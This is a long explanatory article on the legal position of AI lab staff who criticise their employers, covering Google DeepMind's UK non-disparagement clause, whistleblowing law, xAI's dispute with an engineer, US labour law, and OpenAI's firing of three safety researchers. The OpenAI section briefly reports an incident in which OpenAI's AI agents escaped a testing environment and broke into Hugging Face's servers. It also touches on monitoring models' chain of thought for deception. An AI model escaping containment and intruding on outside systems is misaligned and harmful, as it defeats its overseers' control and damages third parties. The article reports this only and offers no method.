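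Her complaint was about military work, but the clause covers criticism on any subject. In a post reproduced in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), the machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote that the contracts made staff scared to speak about AI safety as well as warfare.

Dozens of British employees discussed the clause on an internal platform, and some posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. They wanted Google to remove the ban from contracts that staff had already signed. One employee said the public "deserves to know" about possible harms and often has no other way to find out (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). An employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

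According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post based its report on one contract and interviews with two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. That is a small sample, and nobody has published how many staff the clause binds. But Google did not deny that the clause existed.

Liguori also argues that "Criticism is not disparagement", Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. A judge might agree that a ban on disparagement leaves room for measured criticism, but a researcher would find out only after speaking. Liguori looked at other frontier labs' terms and found none as restrictive. Labs rarely publish their contracts, so she may have missed some, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both cut back their own clauses in 2024.

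### Google's assurance

In early November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google also removed the post-employment ban on criticism from new hires' contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson saying that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The company added that staff could raise concerns through internal channels.

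An assurance like this has some legal weight in England. If a company says it will not rely on a contract term and someone acts on that statement, a court can stop the company from going back on it if that would be unfair. This doctrine, promissory estoppel, would probably protect a former employee who criticised Google after hearing the executive's statement. It would help less if the employee spoke after Google withdrew the assurance, because a company can often restore its rights for the future by giving reasonable notice.

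The assurance also covers only former staff. Current staff can still be dismissed for public criticism, and both groups still have confidentiality duties. A researcher who plans to spend decades in the field may reasonably want a stronger guarantee than one executive's word.

Google could easily settle the matter by writing to all its British staff to release them from the clause, since few would object to losing a restriction. By 1 December it was considering amending existing contracts retroactively, according to Steinhorn, who credits Liguori's campaign. No other outlet seems to have reported this. Steinhorn's article is weak evidence of what Google will do, because it relies on Liguori and anonymous union supporters, and her newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, a labour advocacy firm.

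Liguori's experience also casts some doubt on the internal channels. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus, the cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon have with Israel, at a team meeting. She said that a senior manager refused, and that when she posted news articles about the project internally, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. A researcher worried about a failed safety test might get a much better hearing, because DeepMind employs people to study safety.

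### What British whistleblowing law protects

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void so far as it would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content and recipient. DeepMind's clause therefore can't stop a researcher from making a protected disclosure, but section 43J doesn't protect any other criticism.

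The worker must disclose information, and must reasonably believe both that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing. The kinds most relevant to AI are:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- danger to anyone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely in the future, and it can take place abroad or breach another country's law. The worker's belief can be mistaken as long as it was reasonable. But a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, so the Official Secrets Act could exclude some disclosures about military work.

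To count as information, a statement has to include facts. In an example judges have used, a nurse who says that nobody has cleaned the hospital's wards for two weeks and that needles are lying around has disclosed information, but one who says only that the hospital is ignoring health and safety rules has probably just made an allegation. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal warned against treating information and allegations as mutually exclusive, since an allegation can contain facts. It asked whether the statement was specific enough to be capable of showing one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing.

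The conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer. A worker who tells the employer, or a lawyer while seeking legal advice, faces no further test. The worker can also tell a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, that the government has listed for a particular subject. The worker must then reasonably believe that the matter falls within that subject and that the information is substantially true. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for dangers from work. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not seem to be on it, so a researcher may have no obvious regulator to approach about a dangerous model.

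A worker who goes to the press must meet several conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. One of the following must also apply:

- the worker has already reported substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person;
- the worker reasonably believes that the employer would punish them for doing so;
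- there is no prescribed person for the subject, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence.

When a tribunal decides whether going to the press was reasonable, it considers how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, who received the information and what the employer did about any earlier report. If the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious", a worker does not have to meet any of the three alternatives but still has to meet the other conditions.

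Dismissing someone mainly for making a protected disclosure is unfair dismissal, however short their service, and the compensation has no upper limit. Former staff can also make protected disclosures. If Google sued a former employee for breaking the clause by making one, section 43J would be a defence.

### Why a forecast of catastrophe may not qualify

Suppose a DeepMind researcher learns that a model due for release next month gives untrained people working instructions for making a dangerous virus. Internal tests have shown this repeatedly, but managers have decided to release the model anyway. The researcher has specific facts that tend to show a likely danger to people's health, so telling a manager would be protected. If the researcher did that and the company still went ahead, telling a journalist would probably be protected too, provided the researcher left out details that could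 help someone make the virus.

Now suppose the same researcher resigns and writes that the race between labs will probably lead to AI that nobody can control, and that Google should slow down. The researcher doesn't discuss a particular model or accuse anyone of breaking the law. Even if the researcher believes that billions of lives are at stake, this warning probably falls outside the statute, because it makes a judgement about the future of an industry and gives few facts about present wrongdoing. If the warning counts as disparaging Google, section 43J would not stop the company from relying on the clause.

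The word "likely" makes this harder for the researcher. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a consultant had warned a company that its planned job cuts could break employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk, and that the information must tend to show a breach is more probable than not. Many researchers who worry about AI catastrophe put its probability well below 50%. On this reading, even a danger as extraordinary as a 10% chance of human extinction may not count as "likely".

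The researcher could reply that *Kraus* was about breaking a legal obligation. For health and safety, the statutory test is whether someone is likely to be "endangered", and people can be in danger even if they will probably escape harm. This reading is sensible, since a factory with a one in ten chance of exploding endangers its workers. But no tribunal seems to have applied it to a forecast about AI, and the researcher would still need facts to support the estimate. The exception for exceptionally serious wrongdoing would not help, because it relaxes the rules about whom to tell, not what qualifies for protection.

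Actual warnings from former DeepMind staff have been of this general kind. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that two researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned in September 2026. Chughtai warned that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, and Engels said that advanced systems could cause serious harm in five years. According to a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, Chughtai had worked on safety and alignment at the company and was still optimistic that people could develop AI safely.

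It is unclear whether either man had a British contract. If they did, their statements would show that the clause doesn't silence everyone, and how little section 43J helps with the warnings that safety researchers most often give in public. Such statements may not disparage Google at all, because they are mainly about the technology.

Liguori told Ette Media that she was "disgusted by Google", an opinion that the statute doesn't cover. She also said that Google's staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company that Project Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations. She would have a better argument that this statement was protected, because it is a factual claim.

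Someone who criticised Google without statutory protection might still win in court. A judge could find a lifelong ban too broad to enforce, and Google would find it hard to prove damages. The Human Rights Act 1998 also makes it harder for Google to get an injunction before trial, because the company normally has to show that it is likely to win. But the losing side in an English civil case usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, so a researcher with a good defence might still decide not to risk their savings.

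### A promise made on joining

DeepMind researchers agree to the clause when they join, before they have seen how the company works and perhaps years before it signs the contract or trains the model they later want to criticise. Liguori told Breese that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined in May 2023, and by the time she objected to it she had already agreed to the clause. Someone who is asked to sign a non-disparagement clause when leaving knows what they would be agreeing not to talk about. Daniel Kokotajlo had already lost confidence in OpenAI when it gave him its release, and he refused to sign.

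A clause in the employment contract also binds everyone who takes the job, whereas some departing staff will always refuse to sign an exit agreement. New staff are unlikely to negotiate over the clause because they are thinking about pay and research and don't expect to become critics.

DeepMind's clause is also less coercive than OpenAI's. OpenAI threatened to take back shares its staff had already earned, and nobody has reported that DeepMind did the same. A candidate who dislikes DeepMind's terms can turn down the job without losing anything they already own.

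The clause may also be easier to defend as a contract than OpenAI's, because DeepMind gave its recruits a job in return, while OpenAI had trouble explaining what departing staff received for their silence. But DeepMind's recruits could accept the lifelong restriction without a lawyer ever explaining it. British law requires employees to get independent advice before signing away most employment claims in a settlement, but not before signing a contract for a new job.

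Google has a reasonable interest in stopping current staff from attacking it in public, because colleagues have to work together. That interest weakens once someone leaves, and English defamation law still lets the company sue over false statements that cause it serious financial loss.

### Noncompetes and paid leave

Google DeepMind's contracts can also delay researchers' next jobs. A 2025 TechRepublic article, drawing on Business Insider's reporting, described noncompetes that kept some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit, especially if they had worked on Gemini, Google's main AI model. Some senior researchers had to take a year of paid "garden leave", during which they couldn't take another job.

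Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that a DeepMind employee contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape these terms. De Freitas had an interest in hiring such employees because he was a manager at a competitor. A former employee told Business Insider that a year is "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire someone that far ahead. Google called its contracts standard for the market.

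English courts enforce a noncompete only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. A one-year noncompete might be reasonable for someone who knows how Google plans to train its next model, but it would be harder to justify for a safety researcher whose work is mostly published.

A noncompete should not stop a researcher from joining a university or a non-profit that tests models, because neither is a rival in the ordinary sense. Garden leave can still delay these moves. The researcher remains an employee, so the company's ban on criticism and its rules on outside activities and confidentiality still apply in full. Google has told new hires that they are free to criticise it after their employment ends, but someone on a year of garden leave would have to wait a year after they stop work. They also could not easily publish a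 safety tool during that year without permission.

Google pays researchers during this delay, and some may welcome a year's salary for no work. The company wants their knowledge of its plans to go out of date. This protects its secrets from competitors, but it also makes that knowledge less useful to anyone trying to assess its current models.

Some British staff were considering a move to California, which in 2023 extended its ban on noncompetes to agreements signed elsewhere, according to TechRepublic. Moving might not end the dispute, because Google could still ask an English court to enforce an English contract.

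### The London union vote

Some DeepMind staff were already seeking more influence through a union before the dispute over the clause. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98% of the CWU members who voted at DeepMind supported the request, which would create the first union at a frontier lab. That figure covers only existing union members, and Google pointed out that there had been no vote among its staff generally.

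The campaign began mainly as a protest against Google's military contracts, which Google staff also opposed in open letters. The organisers wanted Google to restore its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher hoped for "a seat at the table" when the company reviews the ethics of a project or decides whether to deploy a model.

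A right to refuse would let a safety researcher stay out of a project that seemed dangerous, but not tell the public why. An independent ethics body might help more if it could examine confidential evidence and delay a release.

At the start of December, the vote of all London staff had not yet taken place. Steinhorn reported that the union would negotiate for 1,200 employees if more people voted for it than against. In May, Nolan had put the number of employees at about 1,000. The organisers hoped that more than half of the office would vote, to give the result more authority.

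Winning union recognition would not force Google to negotiate over everything the organisers want. DeepMind argues that a union could bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts or technologies staff work on. This is a fair legal point, because under British law an employer compelled to recognise a union has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree on more. Google could therefore also refuse to negotiate over a lifetime ban on criticism.

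The staff would then have to rely on how much Google needs them. The organisers believe Google needs them a great deal, because researchers with their skills are scarce and DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years. Employees told Steinhorn that managers had been reluctant to push too hard against the union since Liguori went public. Liguori said a strike was not close, but thought the labs could not withstand one because their models need constant work.

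## xAI and an engineer's post about Grok 3

A lab can discourage criticism from current staff by threatening to dismiss them, even without a non-disparagement clause like the one in Google DeepMind's British contracts. Benjamin De Kraker says xAI threatened to dismiss him in February 2025 over a post that mentioned Grok 3, which the company had announced but not yet released.

### The post and the demand

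De Kraker worked on xAI's Human Data team. On 8 February he posted on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owned, his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025) reproduced the list. Three OpenAI models were roughly tied at the top. Grok 3 came next, marked "expected, tbd", ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok 2, which xAI had already released, was near the bottom.

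On 12 February, De Kraker announced that he had resigned. He wrote that xAI had told him to delete the ranking or be fired, because even the words "Grok 3 (TBD)" were confidential. He had refused because he considered the post "very clearly a harmless personal opinion". Musk replied, "That's weird." Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting*, found no sign that Musk took any further action.

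The ranking, the resignation post and Musk's reply were all public. De Kraker is the only source for the demand, including its wording, the reason xAI gave and the threat to fire him. Neither article quotes xAI's message to him or a statement from the company, and Musk's reply doesn't confirm his account. xAI may have had other complaints about him that he left out.

De Kraker suspected that the real problem was ranking Grok 3 below OpenAI's models. "Maybe. Probably," he wrote. Al-Sibai thought this plausible, but neither had evidence of what xAI's managers were thinking.

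### Was the mention confidential?

xAI's confidentiality clause covers non-public information that a competitor could use against it, and Grok 3's existence was not such information. Musk had announced the model on X more than a month earlier, according to Al-Sibai, and De Kraker pointed to an official xAI blog post that discussed it. A competitor could have learned nothing from the name.

xAI would have had a better argument about the model's place in the ranking. Someone on the Human Data team might have seen internal test results, so outsiders could have read second place as a hint about how well Grok 3 performed. De Kraker said he didn't know how good it would be. If so, he disclosed only a guess. If he had seen results, even an informal ranking could have revealed something non-public.

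The engineer seems to have distinguished between his ranking and confidential information. In his resignation post he mentioned a "very cool" feature he had been working on, but declined to describe it because that would be confidential. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February, so any secret in the ranking would have stayed secret for little more than a week.

Whether the post was confidential would have mattered most if xAI had sued De Kraker, and there is no sign that it did. An at-will employer can usually fire someone just because it dislikes a post. Courts can treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer forced it, but xAI could have replied that De Kraker was free to keep his job by deleting the post.

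A safety researcher could face the same demand. Suppose a lab's chief executive has announced its next model, and a researcher there posts that it will probably be easier to trick into giving dangerous instructions. The lab could call the post a leak of test results even if the researcher was only extrapolating from earlier models. The researcher could not easily prove otherwise without describing what they had and had not seen.

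### Open criticism at Google

Google staff criticised their employer much more severely in 2026 and seem to have kept their jobs. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reported that on 27 April more than 600 of them, many from DeepMind, wrote to ask the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI work for the US military. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that they worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They argued that on classified systems, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

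The signatories did not try to keep the dispute inside the company. Bloomberg received a copy of the letter and quoted from it in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Staff wrote that "human lives are already being lost" through misuse of AI, as TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’* reported.

Google signed a deal anyway, allowing the military to use its models for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company told staff it "proudly" worked with the military. A DeepMind researcher said the letter had by then gathered about 1,000 signatures. In 2018, thousands of signatures and several resignations persuaded Google not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut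 down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

Alex Turner, a research scientist in California, criticised the deal under his own name while still employed at DeepMind, calling it "shameful". In a post that Nolan quoted, he wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and that it contained "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

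Turner soon left and published a long account of his campaign. He had posted objections in an internal discussion channel and organised a petition that about 250 colleagues signed. On vacation days he wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment.

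One of Turner's objections concerned AI safety in the narrow sense. Developers can look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Turner argued that a classified military data centre would, by default, have nobody trained to do this.

He was careful about what he disclosed. He avoided journalists throughout the internal campaign. After leaving, he named executives whose inaction had disappointed him. He did not publish the full petition, which he had told colleagues was not public, or describe a private lunch with Google's chief scientist. He did not say that Google had threatened or disciplined him.

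There seem to be no reports of Google firing anyone for signing the letter either. It had practical reasons not to, since some signatories would have been hard to replace and firing hundreds of them would have drawn more attention to the deal. But in 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against another contract, Project Nimbus. The DeepMind researcher who discussed the letter with Nolan insisted on anonymity, so at least one critic didn't feel safe.

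The letter and Turner's posts are evidence that a large lab will sometimes tolerate public criticism from its own staff, but not that the law requires it to. If Google chose not to punish anyone, no court had reason to decide whether it legally could have. What happened to De Kraker doesn't settle the law either, because he apparently never challenged xAI's threat.

### Free speech and private employers

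De Kraker called it "very disappointing" that a company claiming to champion free speech would try to fire someone over an opinion. But the US First Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can generally fire people for what they say without violating it. Musk's public support for free speech gave xAI's staff no legally enforceable right.

Employees of a frontier lab who sign a staff letter on safety also have to rely on a statute or a contract for protection, however important the letter's subject. A researcher at a public university or a government institute that tests AI models has some constitutional protection when speaking as a citizen on a public issue.

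### Section 7 and acting as a group

The most relevant federal statute is the National Labor Relations Act. Section 7 protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, even in workplaces without a union, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains. If a lab fires an employee for protected activity, the employee can win reinstatement and lost pay through the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act.

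Supervisors have no such protection. The Act defines them as people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other staff, or to effectively recommend such decisions. A researcher who manages nobody is usually covered, but one who leads a team may not be, so the exclusion often affects the people who know most about a lab's decisions. Bonifield's *Over 600 Google employees urge CEO Sundar Pichai to reject classified Pentagon* reported the organisers' claim that more than 20 principals, directors and vice presidents had signed the Google letter. Section 7 almost certainly did not protect the vice presidents, even if it protected the engineers who signed.

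The activity also has to involve a group, though one person's act can qualify if that person speaks for colleagues or is trying to get them to act. Under *Miller Plastic*, a 2023 decision, the Board considers all the circumstances when deciding whether an act qualifies. The NLRB's *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity* describes the decision as a return to a long-established test.

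De Kraker's ranking would fail any version of the test because he wrote it alone, it was about which models were good at coding, and he didn't ask colleagues to do anything. He might have had a stronger case with his resignation post, since a rule about what staff can post in their own time is arguably a working condition, but he still spoke only for himself.

A letter with 600 signatures is plainly group action, but it must also be for the employees' "mutual aid or protection", which generally means their interests as workers. In April 2026 the NLRB (2026) summarised a case uncomfortably close to an ethics letter. The Korean Resource Center in Los Angeles had fired an employee for emailing a partner organisation to complain that a planned mural was racially and culturally offensive. The Board accepted that the email grew out of earlier group activity, but upheld the dismissal of the claim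 because the employee had not sent the email for mutual aid or protection.

In another case, Vermont Information Processing, which writes software for the drinks industry, fired four employees over activity that included making and sharing a spreadsheet of their salaries. The Board found this unlawful, and in May a federal appeals court enforced its order in part, according to the NLRB (2026). Unlike the mural, which was about the organisation's conduct towards other people, the spreadsheet was about the employees' own pay.

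Google's letter resembles the mural complaint more than the spreadsheet, as would a letter asking a lab to delay a model because it could harm the public. Staff would have a stronger claim if they asked for enough time to run safety tests, a right to refuse certain work, or protection from retaliation for reporting a failed test, because these demands concern how they do their jobs. The Board could still decide that the letter was mainly about the product.

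Publicly attacking an employer's product adds a further risk. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the US Supreme Court held that a television station could fire technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a dispute with the station over renewing their union contract, but the leaflets didn't mention it. Lab staff who publicly call a model dangerous could face the same argument, especially if they don't explain how the danger relates to their work. Publishing confidential test results would weaken their position further.

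Employees can also challenge the rules themselves. Under the Board's 2023 *Stericycle* decision, a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if a reasonable employee who depends on the job could read it as discouraging section 7 activity, according to the law firm Taft's *A New NLRB Majority*. The employer can defend the rule by showing that a narrower one would not serve a legitimate and substantial interest. A confidentiality policy that seemed to bar staff from discussing pay or workloads could fail this test. But striking down such a policy would not necessarily get De Kraker his job back, because his ranking did not concern working conditions.

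Employees can't bring these claims to court themselves. They file a charge with the NLRB, normally within six months, and its general counsel decides whether to prosecute. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, general counsel Carey (2026) said she had asked the Board to overturn *Stericycle* and planned to challenge *Miller Plastic*. She told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. The Act generally does not cover people who work abroad, so it does not help Google DeepMind's staff in London.

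### Severance agreements after *McLaren Macomb*

Section 7 also limits what a company can ask departing staff to sign. The NLRB's *McLaren Macomb* (2023) concerned a hospital that furloughed 11 employees and offered them severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board held that offering such terms was unlawful if they required employees to give up section 7 rights, whether or not anyone signed.

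The decision has survived so far, but it is vulnerable. On appeal, in *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB*, the Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the Board's new standard was correct. The law firm Fredrikson explains that the standard therefore remained binding on the agency. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance encouraging use of the standard. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reads the withdrawal as a sign that such clauses were no longer a priority.

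The Board nevertheless applied *McLaren Macomb* unanimously in April 2026, in a case against the phone retailer Prime Communications. Two of the three members said they would be open to reconsidering that precedent. In May, an NLRB judge refused to depart from it in a case against Detrex.

Republicans have held a 3–1 majority on the Board since August, which gives them the three votes the Board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. Carey asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a pending case, *Valley Radiology*. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*, employers could regain more freedom to use these clauses if the Board agrees.

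The Board's new majority has begun overturning earlier decisions. In September it scrapped tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. That could affect an employee who posts angrily during a protest over working conditions. The Board does not seem to have decided *Valley Radiology* by early December, so *McLaren Macomb* still applied.

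*McLaren Macomb* would not have helped De Kraker keep his ranking online, because xAI's demand was not a severance agreement. If xAI had offered him one when he left, and he was not a supervisor, the agreement could not lawfully have banned all criticism without an exception for section 7 activity. He does not seem to have said whether xAI offered him a severance agreement.

The decision helps a departing safety researcher mainly indirectly. Saying that a model endangers the public may not be section 7 activity, so a narrow clause could still forbid it. But labs have tended to use broad clauses. If the Board ordered a lab to withdraw a broad clause because it stopped people from discussing working conditions, the researcher would be free of it too. OpenAI's 2024 release made an exception for employees' right to act together. That would have given the company some defence, though the Board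 might have found the exception too vague for departing staff to understand.

### Political activity and off-duty conduct in California

California law protects some speech that section 7 doesn't. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from making rules that control their employees' political activities, and section 1102 bars them from using the threat of dismissal to influence those activities. Neither section requires employees to act as a group or excludes supervisors, so even a vice president could rely on them.

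In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court read "political" to include promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate. De Kraker's list of coding models did neither. The Google letter is more likely to qualify, because military use of AI is a political issue and the signatories were trying to win support for a position on it. Google could answer that they were objecting to a business decision, and that any discipline would be for harming the company, whatever their politics. A court would have to decide the real reason for the discipline.

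A safety letter to a lab's management would raise the same difficulty. Staff would have a stronger case if they publicly supported a bill requiring safety tests before a model's release. Firing an engineer for that support would come very close to what section 1102 forbids. The engineer's case would be weaker if the public statement also quoted unpublished test results, since the lab could say it fired the engineer for the leak.

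California's protection for lawful conduct off duty is narrower than its wording suggests. Section 96(k) of the Labor Code lets the state's Labor Commissioner pursue lost wages for someone whose employer fired or demoted them for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the employer's premises. An opinion that De Kraker posted from home in the evening would fit that wording. But in *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), a state appeals court held that section 96(k) creates no new rights and only lets the commissioner enforce constitutional rights that employees already have.

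A year later, in *Grinzi v. San Diego Hospice*, another appeals court refused to let an employee base a wrongful dismissal claim against a private employer on the First Amendment. Together, the two decisions make it hard for De Kraker or the signatories of a safety letter to argue that a lab can't punish them merely for speaking in their own time.

Section 232.5 is narrower but may be more useful. It bars employers from punishing staff who disclose information about working conditions, even if they act alone. It does not allow staff to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information. A ranking of coding models isn't about working conditions. A safety tester who posted that the team had to work through the night to meet a launch date would have a good claim to protection, but could lose it by also posting the test results.

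## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The dispute was largely over what staff can tell outside safety experts in private, whereas De Kraker's dispute with xAI was over a public post.

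### The researchers and their jobs

Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

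Balesni also worked on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its chain of thought. He dealt with executives and board members over a joint commitment with other AI companies to keep models' reasoning understandable. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

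All three researchers had posted on X in September about safety or the pace of AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reports by CNBC and TechCrunch. The timing is consistent with retaliation but is weak evidence of it on its own, because safety researchers at several labs were posting similar warnings that month.

### OpenAI's account

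OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

On 9 October, after the researchers had replied publicly, OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also gave TechCrunch an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three researchers' safety work and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

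A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside AI evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of it. But OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR in its account to Forlini. Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI meant a different group.

### The researchers' account

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They denied being the source for an article in The Information, a technology news site, about concerns that OpenAI's latest model was hard to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow.

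Each researcher described in a separate post what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety said the company no longer trusted him. The reason, he wrote, was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job." He said OpenAI gave him this reason only orally. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

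Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email, an explanation unrelated to outside groups. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

If these accounts are accurate, "fired for talking to METR" describes Korbak's case and perhaps Balesni's, but not Wang's. OpenAI may have had other reasons that it did not give the three researchers, or that they left out of their accounts. Its public statements discussed the three together, so outsiders can't tell which allegation applies to whom.

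Korbak can reasonably argue that he broke no promise by talking to METR. Confidentiality clauses normally allow disclosures that the job requires, as xAI's does, and OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate. But a contact person does not have permission to share everything. OpenAI may have thought that he told METR more than the audit needed, or shared information before the company had agreed to its release. The researchers wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. If so, Korbak sometimes had to judge what he could say before OpenAI had decided, although the company could reply that he should have asked.

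He could be right about all this and still have no legal claim if his employment was at will.

### Signal chats and a letter from Congress

According to details that emerged later in October, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI suspected that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

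Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side because they are deleted after a chosen time. OpenAI could not read what the researchers had written, and the researchers could not use the messages to show that they had kept the company's secrets. Many people use the setting for privacy. A company facing lawsuits and investigations has a reason to want staff to preserve messages about their work, whatever the messages contain. But when TechCrunch asked, OpenAI did not say which policies the three had broken.

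On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

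The lawmakers added that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This suggests that an internal warning can be correct and still have little effect. It is not evidence that OpenAI fired the people who warned it, because Constantin does not name the two employees.

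The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. Press reports from October do not mention a lawsuit by the three researchers.

The most important missing fact is what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has proof that anything confidential left the company, and whether the person who received it had promised to keep it secret.

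If the dispute is about model design, the same information could be both a valuable secret and a safety problem, because how a model is built affects whether anyone can read its reasoning. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch, Amber Scorah and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, OpenAI had itself published that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. The company could disclose that conclusion without explaining the technique behind it, but a researcher who wanted an outside expert's help in fixing the problem would probably have to explain some of the technique.

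### Whom California law protects staff for telling

Before the researchers had given their side, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, commented on the case in a post that Nolan quoted. He wrote that California generally protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not when they disclose it to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects a disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation.

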